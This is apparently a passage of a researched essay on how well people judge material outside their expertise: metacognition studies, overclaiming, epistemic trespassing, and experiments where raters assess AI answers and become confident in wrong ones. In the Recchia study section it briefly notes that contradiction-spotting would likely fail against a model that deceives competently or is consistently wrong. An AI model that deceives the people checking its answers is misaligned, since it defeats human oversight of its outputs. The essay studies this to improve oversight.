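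The 3% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much is lost when neighbouring experts replace specialists. NIH committees specialise in themes, so even the reviewers who had never cited an applicant usually worked in a nearby area, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Boudreau and colleagues also compared medical researchers with one another, at distances they liken to those between subfields. There is good evidence that closeness affects verdicts, but neither study included laypeople, and they don't show how much better a neighbouring expert judges than a layperson, or how much worse than a specialist.

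### Does good self-monitoring carry over?

A lenient reviewer who knows that a proposal is beyond them can hand it to someone else. One who doesn't know is a bigger problem, so it matters whether people who can tell how well they judge in one field can also tell in another. If this ability is general, people whose confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones well on one task should also score well on this measure on other tasks, whereas if each kind of task needs its own ability, the scores should be unrelated across tasks.

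People's scores for monitoring their own performance correlate across very similar tasks. In *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011) had people judge two unrelated properties of images. People who monitored themselves well on one task also tended to do so on the other, although accuracy on one only weakly predicted accuracy on the other. A 2018 meta-analysis by Rouault and colleagues found a similar link across perceptual tasks involving sight, hearing and touch, but unclear evidence for a link between perception and memory. Many of the earlier studies had tested too few people to detect a moderate correlation.

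In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues tested 181 young adults in Grenoble on four tasks. Participants remembered pairs of words, answered general-knowledge questions, judged which of two circles contained more dots, and added up the numbers in a string such as 7A5N2 while remembering the letters. Each task had 40 questions with two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence in each answer.

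The table shows how strongly people's scores on each pair of tasks correlated. The last two columns concern metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′.

| Pair of tasks | Average confidence | Efficiency (group model) | Efficiency (calculated person by person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Word pairs and letter–number strings | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
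| Dots and general knowledge | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Dots and letter–number strings | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| General knowledge and letter–number strings | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

People who reported high confidence on one task tended to report it on the others. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* tested 473 people on two tasks and found that this tendency, called metacognitive bias, was even more stable, with a correlation of 0.52. A rater who is more confident than colleagues in their own field will therefore probably be more confident than them in a neighbouring one. The correlation compares people with one another, so it doesn't show that each person's confidence stays the same across tasks. In the Grenoble study, average confidence was highest on the task people did best and lowest on the one they did worst.

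The group model suggests that self-monitoring efficiency carries over moderately or even strongly, while the simpler calculation finds very little carry-over. In the study of 473 people, the ordinary correlation for efficiency was only 0.09. By that figure, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on one task would be expected to score less than a tenth of a standard deviation above average on the other, and a company that picked the best self-monitors among biologists tested on biochemistry would gain almost nothing when it moved them to dosing.

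### How much of the weak link is noise?

The scores themselves may be too noisy to reveal a real connection. If random errors in the two scores are unrelated, the correlation a researcher observes is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself. Rahnev found an average reliability of about 0.4 across measures when each score came from 50 judgments, and the Grenoble study had only 40 per task. If both scores had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.2, and a perfect one as 0.4. The correlations of 0.05 to 0.25 in the last column would then correspond to true values of roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

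The group model makes a similar allowance by estimating everyone's scores and the correlations together and giving less weight to uncertain scores. Mazancieux and colleagues tested it on simulated data and found that it came closer to the true correlations than the simpler method when there were 40 questions per task, but that the difference disappeared with 400.

Mazancieux and colleagues adopted the group model after collecting the data, instead of using the analysis they had registered in advance. Its estimates are also very imprecise, and the highest, 0.69, has a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.94. Noise can also raise the correlations, since a participant who is bored throughout will give careless confidence ratings on every task, which makes the scores look more connected than the abilities are. A moderate true correlation seems the best guess, but a weak one is still possible.

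Bias is easier to measure than efficiency, so part of the gap between 0.52 and 0.09 probably comes from the measures. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* used a different measure of self-monitoring and found that people's scores on a memory task had a correlation of 0.37 with their scores on a task that involved learning from changing rewards. That correlation is in the middle of the range, though its 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.59.

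Other evidence suggests that self-monitoring has separate parts as well as shared ones, because it can decline in one domain but not another. Mazancieux and colleagues cite a study of patients with damage to the front of the brain who had become worse at monitoring their visual judgments but not their memory. Meunier Duperray et al. (2025), in *Domain generality or specificity of metacognition in aging*, note that older adults are often worse than younger ones at judging their memory for events but usually judge their general knowledge just as well.

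### From laboratory tasks to professions

These experiments compared tasks that use different mental faculties, such as counting dots and recalling word pairs. They hardly examined differences in what people have learned, which is how biochemistry differs from pharmacy, since both use much the same faculties. The general-knowledge task in Grenoble combined questions about cinema, sport, art, history and geography into a single score. Correlating people's self-monitoring on sport with their self-monitoring on art would have come closer to comparing neighbouring fields, although 40 questions would have been far too few.

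Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that people with good self-monitoring are good at sensing how difficult a question is. If that is what carries over, it may not help a rater much. In the dots task, anyone can see that 49 dots are hard to tell from 50, and people can guess that few others will know an obscure actor. But a biologist rating answers about drug dosing has no such guide. The schedule for methotrexate looks easy, and nothing in the wording shows that a mistake in it could kill someone.

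Even if the biologist's efficiency carried over perfectly to pharmacy, it wouldn't make up for what they don't know about the subject. The signal detection model behind the measure also assumes that correct answers generally feel more correct than wrong ones. That assumption can fail when an answer combines sound biochemistry with a dangerous dose, and a rater who follows the evidence will then be most confident in some of the wrong verdicts.

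## How confident people are when they judge outside their field

A biologist who can't tell whether a dosing schedule is safe will still have some degree of confidence about it. When people know little about a question, their confidence depends partly on whether they recognise the words, how easily the text reads and how expert they believe they are. Experiments with invented terms, and studies of doctors, researchers and journal editors, give some idea of how far this confidence misleads people who have real training in some field.

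### Familiar words and easy reading

People can sense that they know an answer before they have recalled it. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) traced this "feeling of knowing" to how familiar the words in a question are and how much comes to mind in response. Both cues work well enough for a pharmacist judging an answer about dosing, because pharmacists mostly meet its terms when working with doses. A molecular biologist knows the same terms from the laboratory. On reading "methotrexate", the biologist recalls plenty of facts about enzymes and DNA, so the answer feels familiar, even though none of those facts concerns how often a patient should take the drug.

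Fluent explanations can mislead people in a similar way, and AI answers are usually fluent. Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) found that students thought they had learned more from a fluent instructor than from a less fluent one, when they had not.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also tend to think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, and then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. Next they tried to answer a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could answer, and read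 an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the explanation can't just be that any difficult writing task makes people more modest. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people answer an easier question instead. Someone who can pair a phone with a wireless speaker knows how to operate the speaker, and may mistake that for knowing how its parts produce the sound. The illusion seems robust, since *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

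Easy access to information may make the illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes that people may believe they "know" whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI system. A biologist who could find the prescribing information for methotrexate in two minutes might therefore feel no need to look it up.

Fisher and Keil (2016) found that people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics they had picked up in everyday life. When the topic came from the subject they had studied, they overrated their ability to explain it, apparently because they didn't notice how much detail they had forgotten. A biologist who took a pharmacology course 20 years ago may remember having understood dosing and mistake that for understanding it now.

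### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Researchers can test whether people claim knowledge they don't have by asking them about invented terms. Psychologists call it overclaiming when people say they are familiar with such terms. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) used this method in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* to study people who consider themselves experts.

In one of the experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve terms were real, such as "home equity", and three were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers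 accounted for how much they actually knew.

The link between feeling expert and overclaiming was specific to the subject, so people who felt expert in biology overclaimed in biology. When the researchers told 49 people that some terms on their list would be fake, those who saw themselves as experts were still more likely to claim familiarity with fake terms such as "meta-toxins". Bragging is a poor explanation, because people who want to impress have good reason to be careful after such a warning.

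A further experiment tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. The researchers randomly gave people an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher and were more likely to claim to know places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Rating 20 answers about enzymes could have a similar effect on a biologist who then gets one about tablets.

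However, overclaiming, such as saying you know a fake term, is different from giving a wrong verdict with 90% confidence. In *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021) found only a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, and thought the two might be different.

Feeling expert makes people overclaim more, but real knowledge has the opposite effect. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less, though they call this protection "modest". They also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that changed how much people knew. Knowledge reduced overclaiming most among people who saw themselves as experts, who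 are otherwise the most prone to it. More knowledgeable people decided faster and more automatically whether they knew a term, whereas less knowledgeable people thought about it longer and could reason their way into a false sense of familiarity.

### Which effect wins in a neighbouring expert?

These two findings are compatible because each describes the effect of one factor, actual knowledge or self-rated knowledge, with the other held constant. Compared with a layperson, a pharmacist knows more about dosing and rates that knowledge higher, while a molecular biologist knows a little more and may rate that knowledge much higher. Whether the biologist overclaims more than a layperson depends on the size of these two differences and how strongly each factor affects overclaiming.

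There is some evidence that introductory courses can make students overconfident about what they know. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) compared students who took an introductory finance class with students in a different class. Afterwards, the finance students claimed more familiarity with fake finance terms. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. A psychology and law class had the same effect, which was still measurable two years later.

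In two follow-up experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to a short training on GPS or on another topic. The GPS group overclaimed more about GPS and was more confident about real material that the training had not covered, even after the researchers adjusted for test scores. Atir and Dunning say this happened because the training made people feel more expert and gave them a rough understanding of the subject, from which they could guess a plausible but wrong meaning for an unknown term. A biologist has this kind of rough understanding of almost any drug.

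Students also become surer of their wrong answers. Von Hoyer, Bientzle and colleagues (2022), in *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge*, analysed answers from 255 medical and physiotherapy students who judged statements as true or false before and after one course unit. Two groups studied shoulder anatomy and three studied how people walk. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6.

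| Group | Right answers, before and after | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 medical students, shoulder | 64%, 72% | 3.74, 4.64 | 2.73, 3.33 |
| 38 physiotherapy students, shoulder | 67%, 73% | 3.52, 4.72 | 2.58, 3.56 |
| 38 physiotherapy students, walking | 51%, 60% | 4.06, 4.88 | 3.67, 4.35 |
| 37 physiotherapy students, walking | 54%, 54% | 4.07, 4.60 | 3.70, 4.12 |
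| 72 physiotherapy students, walking | 57%, 65% | 4.11, 4.93 | 3.57, 4.34 |

On average, confidence rose by 0.50 standard deviations for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. The fourth group got no better at the test but still became more confident. Only two of the five groups clearly improved at being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

The course may not have caused all of the increase in confidence. No comparison group took the tests without the course, and Fiechter and Kornell (2021) found that answering a factual question once makes people more confident in the same answer the next day. The GPS experiments, which did have a comparison group, are better evidence that teaching itself inflates confidence.

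More training doesn't necessarily make people more willing to admit what they don't know. Von Hoyer and colleagues cite a study by Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues in which first-year medical students marked "don't know" on 71% of the questions they failed to answer correctly. Final-year students did so on only 37%, although they got more questions right overall. Some of this difference is reasonable, since partial knowledge improves the odds of a guess. But a company that relied on raters to say "don't know" would catch a smaller share of the final-year students' failures.

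Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall. They were more confident than the non-experts in their right answers, but also at least as confident in their wrong ones. *The Overconfidence Game*, a summary by the study's funder, the John Templeton Foundation, says the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right.

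An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert is right 85% of the time and reports 90% confidence when right and 70% when wrong. The expert's mean confidence is 87%, two points above their accuracy. Suppose a non-expert is right 60% of the time and reports 75% confidence when right and 68% when wrong. Their mean confidence is about 72%, which is 12 points too high. The expert is less overconfident overall but slightly more confident when wrong.

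Experts judging work in a neighbouring field probably gain confidence faster than knowledge, at least on material that resembles their own field. The evidence is indirect because it comes from students on a first course. Unlike those students, biologists with decades of experience may have learned from past embarrassments where their knowledge ends. A good test would give biologists, pharmacists and laypeople the same list of real and invented pharmacy terms and compare their responses.

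### Should neighbouring experts be confident at all?

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that experts who judge matters outside their field usually shouldn't be confident. He gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, one in chemistry, and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and colds. When medical researchers found that the treatment didn't work as he said, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

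Pauling is an easy case. Ballantyne's main argument concerns ordinary researchers, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. A field is a set of questions. Experts in the field have enough of the relevant evidence, and enough skill in interpreting it, to answer those questions reliably or at least responsibly.
2. Many important questions are "hybridized", meaning that a good answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. To explain the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.
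3. An expert from one field who answers such a question usually lacks some of the evidence or skills from the others.
4. Experts who realise this need a good reason to trust their answer anyway. They could argue that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne considers these defences weak at best.
5. They should therefore learn the other field or become much less confident.

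Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their investigating those questions. He also points out that a person may not need expertise in a field to notice when someone contradicts themselves. Experts can gain some justification for an answer outside their field by checking it with a trusted colleague from that field, much as a rater can pass a verdict to a specialist.

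The argument fits the methotrexate answer well, because whether the whole answer is right depends on both biochemistry and pharmacy, and the biologist has the evidence for only one of them. The argument's weakest step is the fourth, since whether a skill carries over is partly a factual question that depends on the skill and the task.

Watson, a philosopher who also works as a clinical ethicist, replies that judging outside one's field is justified more often than Ballantyne allows. He argues that Ballantyne treats fields as separate when many overlap. He imagines a haematologist, a specialist in blood diseases, who is in charge of a patient's care. An oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the haematologist rejects the advice, knowing that the patient can't get the nutrition a transplant requires.

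The haematologist relies on what the two specialities share, including knowledge of organ systems and of how patients' circumstances affect treatment, and on a fuller view of this patient. She needs none of the three defences, because she doesn't deny that oncology matters, claim that blood tests settle the question or pretend to be an oncologist. Watson calls this being a good neighbour instead of a trespasser. He also cites research in which team-based medicine reduced errors by around 20%. That research supports specialists working together, which Ballantyne also favours, more than one judging alone.

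Watson's example works partly because the haematologist rejects a plan. One serious fault is enough to reject a plan, and she found one using her own knowledge. To approve the transplant, she would have needed to know that every part of the plan was sound, including the oncology.

Raters face the same asymmetry. If the biologist is 98% sure that an answer misdescribes an enzyme, they can mark the answer incorrect with 98% confidence and ignore the dose. If they are instead 98% sure that the biochemistry is right, and know only that about 80% of such answers give a safe dosing schedule, they shouldn't be more than 80% confident that the whole answer is correct. If the two parts are independent, their confidence should be about 78%. A biologist who reports 95% has treated their confidence in the biochemistry as confidence in the whole answer, including the dose they couldn't check.

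### How much researchers think they know about other disciplines

People don't seem to feel expert in every subject just because they are expert in one. In *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017) surveyed 380 researchers with doctorates and 401 students in history, medicine, physics or psychology at Swedish universities. Participants rated their own knowledge of several areas in each of the four disciplines as a share of "all there is to know", including what nobody has discovered yet.

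Participants in the first study reported how much they did *not* know, and those in the second reported how much they did know. The paper presents both sets of answers so that a higher number means more knowledge.

| What people rated | Researchers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Own discipline, first study | 29.7% | 18.8% |
| Own discipline, second study | 25.9% | 16.2% |
| Other disciplines, first study | 12.0% | 10.0% |
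| Other disciplines, second study | 8.3% | 9.2% |

Researchers rated their knowledge of their own discipline much higher than students rated theirs, but the two groups gave similar ratings for other disciplines. This is evidence against the idea that a doctorate makes people feel knowledgeable about everything. It also contradicts the saying that the study was designed to test, that the more you know, the more you realise you don't know.

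The survey didn't check anyone's knowledge, so we can't tell whether 12% was too high or too low. Only about a fifth of those invited completed the first study, and people who answer it may be unusually reflective. The disciplines are also far apart, and a biologist rating an answer about a drug they have used for years has much more reason to feel expert than a physicist does about history. Someone can also admit to knowing only 10% of medicine and still be confident in their judgment of a particular answer.

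### Doctors judging statements about statistics

Medicine and statistics are more closely related, since doctors regularly use statistical results, although few are statisticians. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test detects it in 90% of those who have it and correctly clears 91% of those who don't. The test will be positive for nine of the 10 ill people and about 89 of the 990 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. Doctors often answer 90%, confusing the chance that an ill person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. In an earlier study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 10% of answers were right when the problem used percentages, compared with 46% when it used counts of people.

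Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, asked whether doctors know when they are wrong about statistics. In an online quiz, 898 French-speaking medical students, trainee doctors and practising physicians judged statements about vaccine efficacy, p-values and test results, much as a rater judges statements in an AI answer. One false statement was that a vaccine with 95% efficacy has only a 5% risk of side effects. Participants answered by moving a slider from "I do not know" in the middle towards "I am sure that this claim is correct" at one end or "incorrect" at the other.

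Participants had low accuracy and were overconfident. But they kept substantial metacognitive sensitivity, meaning they tended to be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

The sensitivity is the more useful result, because the participants' confidence would help someone decide which of their verdicts to check. Some overconfidence is almost inevitable on a hard quiz with this kind of slider, which works like a confidence scale that starts at 50%. However, the participants had volunteered for a challenging quiz, so they may have been more interested in statistics than most doctors.

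### Experts and laypeople forecasting COVID-19

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size*, compared the confidence of 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in Britain, who each made four forecasts in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. For each forecast, participants gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The table shows the percentage of these ranges that contained it.

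| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts: middle guess, range was right | Laypeople: middle guess, range was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000, 36% | 20,000, 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million, 40% | 250,000, 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10, 42% | 50, 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5, 57% | 40, 20% |

A well-calibrated person would expect three of the four outcomes to fall inside their ranges. Among people who answered everything clearly, the experts averaged 1.82 outcomes and the laypeople 0.49. Laypeople knew much less, but they didn't make their ranges nearly wide enough to allow for it. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did only slightly better, averaging 0.68.

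Many of the "experts" in this study came from neighbouring fields. They included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers and 35 clinicians, but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, with some people counted in more than one group. The average of 1.82 therefore mostly describes people from nearby fields. They did far better than laypeople but were still badly overconfident. Their ranges contained the true answer 46% of the time, when they should have done so 75% of the time.

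Each person made only four forecasts, and these were closely related. The researchers estimated infections by dividing deaths by the British death rate, so one wrong belief about the virus could make several answers wrong. They also recruited the experts through social media, and some laypeople found the instructions hard to follow. These problems make the exact averages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap between experts and laypeople.

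Forecasting a new pandemic is also harder than most rating work, because nobody in April 2020 could look up the number of deaths in December the way a rater can look up how patients take methotrexate.

### Journal editors rating research ideas

Academic reviewers often attach a confidence score to their verdict, as did the specialists who graded the two AI-written papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. An editor or conference chair may give confident reviews more weight. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) collected data on how well such scores work for rating ideas in management research.

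Researchers reduced 120 recent management papers to short pitches that gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results and authors' names. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members each read eight pitches and assigned each pitch to one of four quality tiers. They also rated their confidence and their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 5. A rating counted as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the paper. Two management researchers on the team had assigned the journals to tiers.

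The editors were right 36.2% of the time on average, where guessing would give 25%. Their mean confidence was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. Across the 384 ratings, being right had a correlation of 0.056 with confidence and 0.013 with familiarity, neither reliably different from zero. Among 174 junior researchers, who gave 2,530 ratings, the correlation with confidence was 0.095, which is reliably above zero but still tiny. The editors' confidence corresponds roughly to an AUROC2 of 0.53 and the juniors' to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

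With 384 ratings, the editors' true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.16, so the juniors' higher figure doesn't show that they assessed themselves more accurately.

A bigger problem is that the answer key was the journal's tier, which depends on more than the quality of the idea. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was badly done, and a dull one can reach a top journal because the data were excellent. The editors never saw the methods or results, so some of their "mistakes" may have been sound judgments of the idea. They also rarely agreed with one another on the exact tier, although they agreed moderately on which ideas were better. When people are close to guessing, their confidence can't be a very good guide to which of their answers are right, however well they monitor themselves.

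But the pitches did contain information about the tiers, so the editors' low accuracy wasn't due to the tiers being purely random. Gong and colleagues trained small AI models on thousands of earlier management papers labelled by journal tier, and the best one classified 59.2% of the 120 pitches correctly. The models were also more confident when they were right. They may have learned which topics and styles particular journals tend to publish, which is a different skill from recognising a good idea.

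The result for familiarity seems to conflict with the grant-review experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which reviewers closer to a proposal's subject gave it lower scores. That experiment measured closeness from the reviewers' publications and had no correct scores to check theirs against. Gong and colleagues asked the editors how familiar they felt with each topic, and such reports can be wrong, as the invented finance terms showed.

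## How AI-written answers change raters' confidence

The editors who rated management ideas saw only a short pitch. Someone who rates an AI system's answer usually also sees an explanation of why the answer is right, and may know that the system is right more often than not. Agreeing is a sensible default for a rater who knows little about the subject, but a rater who mistakes agreeing with the answer for checking it will be almost as confident when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

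### Talking to a model before judging its answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on this. The first involved 192 people in Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person faced four hard questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first gave a probability for each answer. They then questioned a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, without otherwise using the internet, and gave their probabilities again. The researchers told them that the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

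| | Before talking to the model | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 55% | 71% |
| Typical probability for the model's answer | 53% | 81% |

Copying the model's answer every time would have earned 75%, so people did worse with their own judgment than without it.

A confidence of 81% is only a little too high for a model that is right 75% of the time. The bigger problem is that people's confidence depended so little on whether the model was right. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would have ended at 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one.

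People ended up right on about 82% of the questions the model had got right, and on 72 of the 192 it had got wrong. The researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them, the model had given people the right answer, though it had given the researchers the wrong one. In 12 others, people already knew the answer, looked it up against the rules, apparently chose the opposite of what they meant, or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to different questions. Questioning the model thus helped people overcome about a fifth of its errors. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is wrong but consistent, or one that deceives people competently.

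General reasoning skill helped only a little. Accuracy correlated with scores on a numeracy test (0.25) and a formal logic test (0.15), but had no clear relationship with scores on two other reasoning tests. Telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus had no clear effect either.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, as in a very short debate. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, but they were not clearly more accurate overall. The other participants had better Brier scores, which the researchers attributed to their trusting a model that was usually right. Their better scores don't mean that they could tell when to trust it.

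### Why people and models sometimes do better together

In the earlier trial by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model outperformed the model alone. Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts to find out why. On the MMLU exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the trial with a stronger model showed a larger gap, with 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

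People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so the long conversations may not have caused the mistakes. But the pattern fits Recchia and colleagues' suspicion that people copy the model only when they don't know the answer themselves.

MMLU questions have four options, and the participants scored 57% unaided, which is what they would get by knowing 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. With the strategy of answering that 43% themselves and copying a model with 66% accuracy on the others, they would score about 81% without evaluating any of its arguments. This rough estimate assumes that people always recognise what they know and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the rest. They actually scored 75%, so probably at least one assumption was partly wrong or they didn't always follow the strategy.

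With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy would reach 97% accuracy, a gain of only two points. If the model can answer everything the person can, the strategy adds nothing.

The strategy can't explain why people did better than the model alone on the trial's second task, which was to answer questions about long stories they didn't have time to finish. They could not have known the answers beforehand, and the number of messages made no clear difference. They may have understood some passages better than the model did.

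The strategy also depends on people knowing when their own answers are reliable, and they were poor at this in the experiment with law, medicine and Lojban. When they said before the conversation that they were doing more than guessing, they were right only 60% of the time. Relying on themselves for those questions would probably have been less accurate than relying on the model, which was right on 75% of questions overall.

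Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. People and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but they did better than either alone when the people were better.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, more money and access to the internet. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks. The questions again covered surgery, Lojban and the two areas of law.

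For each question, the freelancers first gave the probability that each of two answers was correct. They then read an answer and explanation by a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and adjusted their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities. Half the freelancers also got a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

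The list didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching online, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later batch of 39 freelancers, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable after a search that finds no problem. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that research exposes a wrong answer with probability s but never casts doubt on a right one. If the research finds nothing wrong, then

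$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25\,(1-s)}$$

Suppose a rater is 75% confident that an AI's answer is correct, then researches it and finds no errors. The rater's confidence should rise to 88% if such research exposes 60% of wrong answers, but only to 77% if it exposes 10%. Raters therefore need to know how likely they were to find an error if there was one, and people working outside their field may have little idea.

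However, this reasoning doesn't justify the freelancers' increased confidence in wrong answers. If people's confidence matches their accuracy before the search and they interpret the results correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers has to fall. Even if they find only 10% of the wrong answers, the average falls from 75% to 69%, because the large drops in confidence on those answers outweigh the small increases on the rest. Unless the freelancers had trusted GPT-4 too little before the search, they must have read too much into what they found. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The freelancers may have become surer of a whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

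Comments from two freelancers who accepted wrong answers from GPT-4 fit this explanation. One, who had found a legal question hard to understand, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The other had found nothing that disputed GPT-4's answer and concluded that it must be right. GPT-4's research lists contributed to such mistakes. For the 12 questions it got wrong, specialists thought that only 39% of its suggestions would steer a non-specialist towards the right answer.

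Ten other people searched online without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%, worse than almost all of those freelancers. Perhaps seeing an AI answer moves everyone's accuracy towards the AI's, which helps weak searchers and holds back strong ones. But ten people are too few to establish this, and the study did not assign people to this group at random.

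### Longer explanations raise confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that an AI answer was right. Some judged multiple-choice answers by GPT-3.5 (released in 2022) or Google's PaLM 2 (released in 2023). The others judged short trivia answers by GPT-4o mini (released in 2024).

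The researchers compared participants' estimates with each model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model calculates for its own answer. Participants could not see this probability. The table shows how often a right answer received a higher probability than a wrong one, where 0.50 is chance.

| Model | Internal confidence | People reading the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
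| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the "discrimination gap". They also found a "calibration gap", meaning people's estimates had a larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

The figures in the table measure how well people told right AI answers from wrong ones. They look like AUROC2, but AUROC2 measures how well people knew which of their own verdicts to trust. The two differ because someone who gives an answer a 10% chance of being right is 90% confident in the verdict "incorrect".

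The size of the calibration gap also depends on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low internal confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who expected the models to do as well as usual would look overconfident on these questions, much as people do on a quiz full of misleading ones.

A second round of experiments varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there were no reasons. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is not a reliable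 difference. The choice of questions can't explain this result, because the same questions appeared with every length of explanation.

People were also much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

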